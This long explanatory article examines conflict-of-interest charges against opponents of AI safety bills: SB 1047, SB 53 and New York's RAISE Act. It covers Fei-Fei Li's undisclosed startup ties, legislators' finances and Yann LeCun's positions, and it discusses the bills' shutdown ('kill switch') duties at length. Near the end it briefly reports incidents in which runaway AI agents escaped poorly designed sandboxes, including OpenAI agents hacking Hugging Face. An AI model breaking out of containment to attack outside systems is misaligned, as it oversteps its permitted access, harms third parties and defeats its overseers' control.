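# Conflict-of-interest charges against opponents of AI safety bills

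## What a conflict-of-interest charge claims, and the three bills it was made about

On 6 August 2024, *Fortune* published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. It opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Supporters of the bill objected that Li had founded an AI startup, World Labs, and that the article did not mention this.

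A conflict-of-interest charge is a public accusation that contains up to three claims: that the speaker has a financial tie to a company with a stake in the bill, that the speaker did not disclose the tie, and that the tie shaped what the speaker said. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Opponents of AI safety bills in California and New York have faced such charges since 2024, and so have some of the bills' supporters.

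### What counts as a conflict

The standard definition comes from a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health. The committee's report, *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Lo and Field, 2009), defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a doctor or medical researcher, the primary interest is the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and the wish to help friends or students. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate, though the committee did not think it more corrupting than the other interests.

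On this definition, a conflict of interest is part of a person's situation and exists whether or not the person gives in to it, and pointing it out is not a judgment of anyone's character. The committee also disliked the common distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, which suggests that a conflict becomes real only once it has biased someone's judgment. The committee reasoned that by then the person has committed a different offense, such as scientific misconduct or taking a kickback.

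The definition needs some care when applied to a fight about legislation. The concept comes from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act on someone else's behalf, and it assumes that others have entrusted the person with a judgment. A professor who advises the public as an independent expert is in roughly that position. A venture capitalist who writes to a senator about the damage a bill would do to investment has an obvious financial interest, but not a conflict of interest, because no one has entrusted the investor with a judgment.

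### What each claim needs by way of evidence

A financial tie usually leaves records, such as a company registration, a funding announcement or a grant agreement. For example, Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that World Labs had raised $230 million. The accuser must also show that the company stood to gain or lose from the bill. That depends on the bill's text on the day the person spoke, and the text of SB 1047 changed a good deal between June and the end of August 2024. The size of the interest matters too. Lo and Field's committee suggested comparing a secondary interest with the typical income of people in the same profession, and considering how long and how close the relationship has been.

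The evidence for a charge of non-disclosure is the article, letter or testimony itself, along with any note about its author. Disclosure here means stating the tie where the audience reads or hears the argument, so a tie that readers could find only by searching is public but not disclosed. A missing statement proves an omission, but to call it concealment the accuser would have to show that the speaker meant to hide the tie. Whether any rule required the statement is a separate question, and the answer differs for a magazine contributor, a lobbyist and a government adviser.

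Influence is much harder to show because it depends on what the speaker would have said without the tie, which nobody can observe. There is sometimes indirect evidence, such as whether the speaker held the same view before the tie began or changed it soon afterwards, and whether people with the same expertise and no tie agree. Another kind is a statement against interest, in which the speaker takes a position that would lose them money or standing if it prevailed.

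The Institute of Medicine committee declined to look into motives. It argued that outsiders cannot reliably infer them from decisions that mix many considerations, and that a serious attempt would be slow and would invade people's privacy. An institution doesn't need to know motives, because it can act on the risk alone by requiring disclosure or keeping a researcher off a trial. Someone who says publicly that money produced an argument is making a stronger claim than those rules depend on, and should have evidence that it did.

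Replies to the charge often fail too. The committee noticed that people accused of a conflict often say they would never let money affect their decisions, which addresses only the claim about influence and not the other two. Another common reply is to ask critics to judge the argument and ignore the shares. The committee objected that the people affected by a medical decision often cannot judge it, or can do so only after the damage. That objection is weaker for a bill, because anyone can read its text and rebut its opponents. Yoshua Bengio (2024), another leading AI researcher, answered Li in the same magazine nine days later, and the AI commentator Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, disputed Li's account of what the bill required. The objection still has some force, because few readers of *Fortune* were going to work through a technical bill themselves.

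### SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill passed both houses of the California legislature in its final form on 28 and 29 August 2024. Its duties applied to developers of "covered models". The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047* (2024) that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what any model had used by June of that year.

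A developer of such a model would have had to publish a safety protocol, test the model before release, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Crimes an AI system carried out with little human oversight also counted if they did damage on that scale. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

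Developers would have been liable for failing to take reasonable care. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, or to an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that barely met the $100 million threshold, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

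The duty that caused the most alarm was "full shutdown", which required developers to be able to stop a model's training and operation promptly. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, pointed out that they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine. The Assembly committee's June amendments exempted modified copies and other derivatives outside the developer's control, and the final text limited the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer".

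This did not solve the open-weight problem, because a developer still had to test for what others might do by modifying the model after release. The committee's staff favored the bill but doubted that an original developer could guarantee safety against fine-tuning on the scale the bill then allowed. They cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 training examples are enough to start changing a model's behavior.

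Further amendments in August partly addressed the objection. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from all duties, dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications, and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. *SB 1047 is Amended*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, still called the result "a kind of purgatory for open models".

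SB 1047 had its own conflict-of-interest rule. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. No one with a financial interest in an entity the board regulated could have served on it, so the industry member could not have held shares in any of the companies that knew most about covered models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even for basic functions, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). He then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on a replacement.

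### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, drew on that group's report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law relies on publication and prescribes no particular safety standard. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one as a frontier developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must issue a basic transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Legislators narrowed the bill before it passed by removing independent audits that would have begun in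 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing and, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul bargained for most of the time she had to sign or veto it. City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, described the outcome as essentially a rewrite based on California's law.

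The final RAISE Act dropped the ban on deployment and replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and that developers no longer had to publish safety plans before release. The policy-tracking firm MultiState noted in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that the final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, far shorter than California's.

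Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but the enacted text did not yet include the agreed revisions, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. She signed an amending bill with those revisions on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

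SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

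Both laws could still change. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine considered these two laws prime targets. New York could also tighten its rules, since the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write them. Hochul has said that the state could require a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027.

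### Who stood to gain or lose

All three bills put their direct costs on large developers. SB 1047 called for testing, audits and penalties that grew with the size of the training run. The two laws mostly impose paperwork and reporting costs, and New York's also charges developers a share of the oversight office's budget. OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign SB 1047, and trade associations including TechNet opposed it.

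Yet having a stake in a large developer did not determine which side a person took. Fortune (2024) reported that August that Anthropic, after obtaining several amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but stopped short of a formal endorsement. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Opponents could explain such support as regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported their fear that the bill would concentrate AI in a few rich companies. On that theory, a large developer might profit from a rule that its challengers could not afford to follow.

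Publishers of open-weight models had more to lose from SB 1047 than developers that keep their models on their own servers, because they would have been responsible for risks from modifications they could not see or reverse. Meta was the largest company in this position, and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM backed, opposed the bill. Some nonprofit projects had a similar worry. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told Goldman that the bill might also reach models trained by public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers. The difference largely disappears under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require published plans and reports.

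Startups below the threshold would have had no duties. Wiener told a public meeting that "we're not looking to cover startups", as Transformer reported in *Wiener*. The bill could still have affected startups indirectly. Many build products on other companies' open-weight models and would have suffered if those companies had stopped releasing them, and a few hoped to train a $100 million model themselves one day. An accuser who points to someone's shares in a startup therefore has to explain how the bill would have affected that company, which may have been only through its suppliers.

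Investors had the same exposure as the companies they owned, so their exposure varied by fund. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with many AI startups in its portfolio, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later called SB 1047 the worst of the AI bills then in circulation because of the liability it placed on developers, Fortune (2024) reported in December.

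Universities could have both lost and gained from SB 1047. Academic models fell well below the threshold, but students and researchers rely on open-weight models that companies release, a dependence Li's article stressed. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which the August amendments moved to the University of California. It would have given academics computing power they could not otherwise afford, if the legislature had funded it. SB 53 kept the plan, and the RAISE Act exempts academic research.

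Firms that sell safety testing were among the few with a commercial reason to want SB 1047 passed. The bill would have required every covered developer to hire an outside auditor each year, so anyone who owned part of a company able to do that work had a financial interest in its passage. The two later laws, in California and New York, removed most of that incentive. Large developers must say to what extent they use third-party evaluators, but neither law requires an independent audit.

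## A founder's shares: Fei-Fei Li's article against SB 1047

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford professor and co-director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. She became famous for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers used to teach computers to recognize objects, and was later chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. In April 2024, while on partial leave from Stanford, she founded World Labs.

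### World Labs before the article

Reuters broke the news of Li's company in the spring. On 6 May Goldman (2024), in *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game*, reported in *Fortune* that the investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which would soon campaign against SB 1047, and Radical Ventures, a fund that Li had joined as a scientific partner the year before. The company's name and funding were still secret. Goldman contrasted the startup sharply with Li's recent work in Washington, where she had been asking officials for public money so that academic researchers could keep up with industry. Li had told the *Washington Post* that industry develops "profit-driven" technology, while public-sector AI aims to create public goods.

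On 17 July, the *Financial Times* reported the company's name, World Labs, and put its funding at about $100 million. The latest of two rounds had valued it at more than $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024). These figures came from unnamed sources. Li did not respond to requests for comment and both investors declined to comment, according to a summary of the story by Eulerpool, a financial data site. By the end of July, anyone who followed the business press could have known that Li had an AI company and that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it, although the company had not yet announced itself.

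Li had also come out against the bill by then. In a 15 July article on the fight over SB 1047, Goldman named her among the critics and identified her as a Stanford professor.

### What Li argued, and how *Fortune* introduced her

Li's article appeared in *Fortune*'s commentary section on 6 August. She called the bill well-meaning but predicted that it would do the most harm to "the public sector, academia, and 'little tech,'" which she said were already at a disadvantage to the tech giants.

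Li wrote that no developer can foresee every use of a model, so holding the original developer liable for other people's misuse would make developers defensive. She also objected to the shutdown duty, which she and other opponents called a "kill switch". If programmers feared that the programs they downloaded and built on might be deleted, she argued, they would be much less willing to write code and collaborate, and this would "devastate the open-source community". Her last objection concerned universities, whose students learn from open-weight models and have far less data and computing power than companies do.

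Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes and set an arbitrary threshold. She acknowledged that academic models fell below it, but argued that serious public investment in AI would push universities' models above it. She said she was not against regulating AI, and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

*Fortune*'s author note described Li as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". It did not mention World Labs or any other employer, past or present, including Stanford, Google and Radical Ventures. Li could have disclosed her role at World Labs when she wrote about "little tech", since she was running a small tech company at the time, but she wrote about such companies as an outsider would.

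Two other publications introduced Li similarly that month, giving her academic posts but not mentioning the startup. The Markup (2024), a news site that covers the tech industry, called her a Stanford professor and former Google Cloud scientist. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce and an opponent of the bill, called her a professor and co-director of the Stanford institute.

### From *Fortune* to Congress

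On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described such intervention in state legislation as rare. They argued that methods for measuring AI risk were "still in their infancy" and that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*.

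Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, published her own statement against the bill within days. The journalist Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the letter and the statement both cited Li's article prominently. Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Neither document mentioned World Labs or its investors, so both presented Li's opinion as that of an independent academic.

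It is harder to tell how much the article changed anyone's mind in Congress. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter that Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August, one day after Li's article appeared. Lofgren made the same points as Li about kill switches and open models but did not cite her in the footnotes, which cited an academic paper on open models and a federal report that advised against restricting them for the time being. Work on such a detailed letter probably began before Li's article came out.

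In a second letter, on 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo of Palo Alto, another of the eight, said they had relied on the scientists, engineers and lawyers on the Science Committee's Democratic staff in reaching their view (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They said the staff were in constant contact with academics, civil society groups, companies of all sizes, open-source developers and venture capital. They praised some of the August amendments but still opposed the bill. Li's article gave the lawmakers a famous name to cite, but they would very likely have opposed SB 1047 without it.

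### The charge after the veto

World Labs launched publicly in September 2024 with $230 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures. The venture arms of Nvidia, AMD, Adobe and Databricks also invested, Data Phoenix reported. The company declined to confirm its valuation, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*.

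From then on *Fortune* named World Labs when it wrote about Li. Brice's report on the veto, on 29 September, mentioned the company and its $230 million in the same sentence as Li's opposition to the bill. A later *Fortune* profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, listed her as the company's cofounder and chief executive and mentioned the August article a few lines later.

Garrison Lovely made the sharpest form of the charge in The Guardian on 16 October, accusing Li of having "parroted Andreessen Horowitz's misleading talking points" in *Fortune* while "never disclosing that she runs a billion-dollar AI startup backed by the firm". Lovely thus alleged all three parts of a conflict of interest charge, namely a financial tie, a failure to disclose it, and its influence on what Li wrote. Shakeel Hashim made a different accusation in *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, published in Transformer, the newsletter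 Hashim edits. Hashim wrote that Li had argued "falsely" about the shutdown duty, but did not mention Li's company.

The bill's supporters had said little about World Labs in August, when the information was already available. Marcus disputed Li's article but was "sure" she had argued in good faith. Later that month, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, answered the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi complained that their arguments "clearly echo talking points" of the industry, but did not mention Li's company.

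Neither Li nor *Fortune* appears to have replied publicly to the charge. Lovely's *Guardian* article includes a response from Pelosi's office but none from Li.

### What World Labs stood to lose

Li founded the company and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main investors, so the tie is not in dispute. Her own share is not public, but even a tenth of a company worth $1 billion would be $100 million on paper, far more than a professor earns. Lo and Field's committee suggested measuring a financial interest against typical incomes in the profession, and by that standard hers was large.

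World Labs would almost certainly not have been a covered developer under the bill. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted on 19 July that the version then before the Assembly already set the cost threshold at $100 million of computing for one model. If the press reports were right, World Labs would have had to spend everything it had raised on a single model's computing to reach that threshold. Even with the $230 million announced in September, one such model would have taken more than 40 percent of the money.

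A company could also have become covered by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Andreessen Horowitz could name three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, that had used that much computing in total.

The firm nevertheless insisted that the bill would catch startups. In its letter of 2 August to Wiener, it claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, and mentioned that several of its own companies had raised well over that sum. But the amount a startup has raised is a poor measure of whether the bill would cover it, because the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and funding also has to cover salaries, failed experiments and other models. The firm's stronger argument was that a new state agency would have been able to change the thresholds from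 2027, so a company safely outside the bill in 2024 could not be certain of remaining exempt.

Li's interest in the bill therefore came mainly through her investor, Andreessen Horowitz, which told Wiener that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms. Li had taken its money that spring and might well need more. A founder in that position has some reason not to oppose her backer on an issue it cares about, although nothing suggests that the firm asked her for anything. Like other startups, World Labs could also have been harmed indirectly by the bill if it built on open-weight models, but outsiders couldn't judge how much this mattered because the company was still working in secret.

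Li's position at Radical Ventures attracted less attention, but it may have been more relevant to the bill. Goldman's article in May noted that Radical had also invested in Cohere, which develops large language models, the kind of model SB 1047 was written for. Cohere was more likely than World Labs to eventually train a model the bill covered. The press reports did not give the terms of Li's role, so it is unclear whether she had a share in the fund's profits.

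### The missing disclosure

The claim that Li's article did not disclose the tie is correct. *Fortune* had reported on the company and its backers in its newsletter three months earlier, so the tie was public, but readers would have had to look for it.

It is less clear who was responsible. Contributors often supply their own biographical notes and editors often shorten them, and nobody has explained how this one came about. Li may not have wanted to name World Labs because it had not yet launched. But a phrase such as "founder of an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz" would have disclosed the tie without revealing anything that *Fortune* had not already printed. There is no evidence that either Li or the magazine set out to hide it. It is also unclear whether *Fortune*'s rules for outside authors required a disclosure.

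Because of the omission, Pelosi and the eight members of Congress could cite the article as the testimony of an academic, and their readers had no reason to wonder who else had an interest in it. If the *Fortune* article had included a one-sentence disclosure, the lawmakers would have had to either repeat it or knowingly leave it out.

### The kill switch on 6 August

Li wrote that the bill required every model over the threshold to have a mechanism "by which the program can be shut down at any time", and that developers would worry about losing the programs they had downloaded. Hashim called this argument false. It can be compared with the 3 July version of the bill, which was current when Li's article appeared and which the legislature did not amend again until 19 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

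Wiener had said since 1 July that the shutdown requirement applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this in its August letter, arguing that the July text required a shutdown capability for all covered models, whether or not the developer still controlled them, and that the condition of control applied only to "covered model derivatives". The firm's objection to the drafting had some merit. The legislature later applied the condition to covered models as well as their derivatives, which it would hardly have needed to do if the July wording had been perfectly clear.

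Li's argument fails even on the firm's reading. She was worried about people who download a model and build on it. A downloaded and modified copy is a derivative, and the firm conceded that the shutdown duty applied only to derivatives in the developer's control. So the July text did not require Meta, for example, to be able to delete a modified copy of its model from a student's computer. Within days, Marcus told Li that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open-source models once they had left the developer's control.

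A narrower version of Li's argument would have been sound. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the attorney general could have asked a court to order the shutdown or deletion of a covered model, and businesses that relied on the developer's servers might then have lost access without warning. Li could also have rested her case for open-source software on liability, which does not depend on a kill switch. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did this when he told Roll Call that a developer who had tested a model properly might be held liable after someone else modified it. Li raised liability too, but she used more dramatic language about the kill switch, and that part of her article was wrong.

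"Falsely" is therefore a fair description of what she wrote about downloaded models, but that doesn't show she knew it was false. The bill had been through several versions by August, and lawyers were still arguing about this clause.

### Li's case and her investor's

Lovely implies, with the word "parroted", that Li got her argument from Andreessen Horowitz. The timing fits, since the firm sent its letter to Wiener four days before her article appeared. The firm had also warned in an earlier open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and harm small businesses, and Li used the same verb about the "open-source community". Li and the firm both objected to developer liability, the kill switch and the treatment of open models.

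However, Li's article differs from the firm's letter more than the word "parroted" suggests. Most of the letter is legal argument about interstate commerce, the penalty of perjury and vague definitions, and Li used almost none of it. The firm warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch and that developers cannot know before training whether a model will be covered, whereas Li worried that nobody would build on software that could disappear. Lofgren came much closer to Li's argument in her letter of 7 August, where she wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system if "the developer could pull the plug at any time". This mistaken idea was evidently circulating among the bill's opponents, and the published documents do not establish who had it first.

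Li added a case for universities, which has no counterpart in the firm's letter. It was one of her three main objections, and she returned to it when she criticized the threshold. Goldman's May article shows that she was already pressing officials for public investment in academic AI when her company was just starting. There is no similar record of her views on SB 1047 before she founded World Labs, so the usual before-and-after comparison is possible for only half of her argument.

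Other academics objected to the bill on similar grounds. CalChamber reported a statement of opposition from faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses, joined by postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They warned that the bill would discourage the release of open models and harm research. Some signatories may have had industry ties that CalChamber did not list, but it is hard to believe that an investor's money explains the views of graduate students on nine campuses. The signatories did share another interest with Li, since their work depended on models that companies give away. Readers can infer that interest without a disclosure, because it comes with being an academic AI researcher.

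Their statement was more careful than Li's article. The signatories criticized "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models", which implies that the bill contained exemptions. Li did not mention any. The statement weakens the charge of influence by showing that a researcher could oppose SB 1047 over open models without any help from Andreessen Horowitz. But it also lends the charge some support, because people with the same concern described the bill more accurately than she did. Her error might have come from a biased reading, haste, or trusting someone else's summary. The public record does not show which, and Lovely offered no evidence beyond the tie and the resemblance.

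### The legislators' own ties

Lovely also criticized the politicians who had cited Li. Members of Congress have a duty to the public, so the term "conflict of interest" fits them more easily than it fits an investor, although here they were publicly supporting one side and had no vote on the bill.

Lovely reported that Lofgren, Eshoo and their colleague Ro Khanna had together received more than $4 million in political contributions from the tech industry over their careers. Google, which opposed SB 1047, was the largest source, with nearly $1 million. In 2021, reporters discovered that Lofgren's daughter was a lawyer at Google. A watchdog group then asked Pelosi to have Lofgren step back from antitrust oversight, but Eshoo and Khanna defended Lofgren, and she kept her roles.

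The contributions are weaker evidence of influence than their size suggests. All three represented districts in Silicon Valley, where a politician will raise money from tech companies and their employees and hear their arguments almost regardless of what she thinks about AI. Lofgren's daughter's job at Google is a closer tie, because the company had a direct stake in the bill. Lofgren's letters about SB 1047 do not mention the job, but it had been public for three years, and Lovely did not show that it affected her position on the bill.

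Pelosi's case involved the most money. Her financial disclosure for 2023 showed that her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. When Lovely asked whether this was a conflict of interest, her spokesperson said that Pelosi "does not own any stocks" and has "no prior knowledge or subsequent involvement in any transactions".

The reply addresses a suspicion of insider trading, which was not the question. The value of a spouse's holdings changes no matter who picks them, and Pelosi had signed the form that listed them. Three of the four companies rent out computing power on a large scale, and the July version of the bill would have required operators of computing clusters to find out whether a customer meant to use them for a covered model. But compliance would have cost these companies little relative to their size, so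 it would probably have had only a slight effect on their share prices. Like Li's tie, Pelosi's is documented but was not mentioned in her statement. Unlike Li's, it was listed on an official form meant for the public to consult.

Politico raised a different motive for Pelosi's opposition, unrelated to shares. Wiener was expected to run for her seat in Congress when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi rejected the suggestion on KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, saying that Politico's sources "don't know what they're talking about" and that her opposition "has nothing to do with elections". The wish to help a relative, like money, is a secondary interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, but no financial form would have recorded it.

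## Employers and investors: Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the venture firms

Reports of Yann LeCun's opposition to SB 1047 routinely named his employer, Meta, and the venture capital firms signed their own letters. Nobody could accuse these opponents of hiding a tie, so the charge against them is about how much their financial interests should count against their opinions. Fei-Fei Li's readers, by contrast, would have had to look up her company. Andrew Ng falls between Li and LeCun, since his business interests were public but reporters seldom mentioned them alongside his opinions.

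### What Meta had at stake

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill. He joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 and remained a professor at New York University. In 2024 he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

Meta had an interest in SB 1047 because of Llama, its family of open-weight language models. By August 2024 people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The bill would not have covered any version then available. Meta had trained the largest with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 percent of the bill's threshold, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that the next generation could easily exceed it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) quoted an estimate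 that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, Meta would have reached the threshold in about eight months.

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Senator Wiener a five-page letter opposing the bill. It was the first time Meta had publicly fought a state AI rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but objected that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments were still working out which tests to use, and that it put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems* (Nguyễn, 2024) quotes a passage in which he added that the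 bill would make AI "less safe" and endanger the open models that startups rely on.

Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Nathan Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, told GovTech that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public without good reason "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences".

Meta's motive for making these claims was obvious, but most of them could be checked regardless. Sherman was right that no agreed tests for catastrophic risk existed, but their absence had not stopped Meta and other major AI companies from voluntarily promising the White House that they would test their models. His complaint about open models was the strongest part of the letter, and also the part where Meta had the most to lose.

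### LeCun's own arguments

LeCun had publicly opposed the bill by mid-July. Goldman listed him as one of the critics who warned, among other things, that the bill could stifle startups and open-source developers. Meta was making the same argument.

His second argument went further than Meta's. Sherman had accepted that there was a danger worth guarding against, but LeCun thought the bill's supporters were worrying about systems that nobody would build for a long time. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill, and Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of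 their employer's lead".

His remark about employers resembles a conflict-of-interest charge, since he was saying that people's jobs had biased their judgment. But he was accusing them of overconfidence, not of acting for money.

LeCun's forecast of slow progress has not held up well. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made large exceptions for mathematics and software development, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. A reader who distrusted the forecast in 2024 because LeCun worked for Meta would have reached the right conclusion for a poor reason. Meta was investing heavily in large language models at the time while LeCun was telling people they were a dead end, so his doubts did not come from his employer.

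The press consistently identified LeCun with Meta. VentureBeat called him chief AI scientist at Meta, and Goldman called him Meta's chief scientist. In August, Fortune (2024) wrongly called him "chief AI officer" but named the right employer. None of them mentioned New York University. Calling him only a professor there would have been accurate but would have left readers as badly informed as Li's were.

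### After Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, which allows a rough test of whether his employer had shaped his views. In June 2025 Meta had moved its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Meta was pushing harder into language models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Meta AI chief raises $1 billion to move beyond LLMs* (2026). LeCun wanted to build "world models", systems that predict the results of their actions. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reported his view that Meta was too focused on short-term gains to have room for this work.

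Within a month of announcing his departure, LeCun was in talks to raise money for a startup, AMI Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, according to Smith (2025). In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at that valuation. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors.

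LeCun did not soften his opposition to regulation after Meta stopped paying him, as he might have if the pay had been his main reason for it. In June 2026 he attacked a US ban on foreigners using Anthropic's most advanced models, telling a trade fair in Paris, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He said in an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), that he was not worried by a recent series of incidents with runaway AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

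In Seoul, LeCun opposed calls to slow AI development, but said that with proper safety standards AI was safer to develop than a jet aircraft. Faisal (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that he was still defending open models in November, this time against Anthropic's chief executive. His position has changed little since 2024. He accepts safety standards in general but objects to rules that would slow research or restrict open models.

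The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because LeCun exchanged one interest for another. AMI Labs is also committed to open source, so a law that discouraged open models could hurt it too. His stake in the company, which is valued at $3.5 billion, is probably worth more to him than his job at Meta was, although neither the value of his stake nor his Meta pay is public. He may also still own Meta shares. The questions have changed as well, since the remarks above concern export bans, accidents and a proposed slowdown rather than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Pride could also keep a well-known scientist from abandoning a position he has argued for years.

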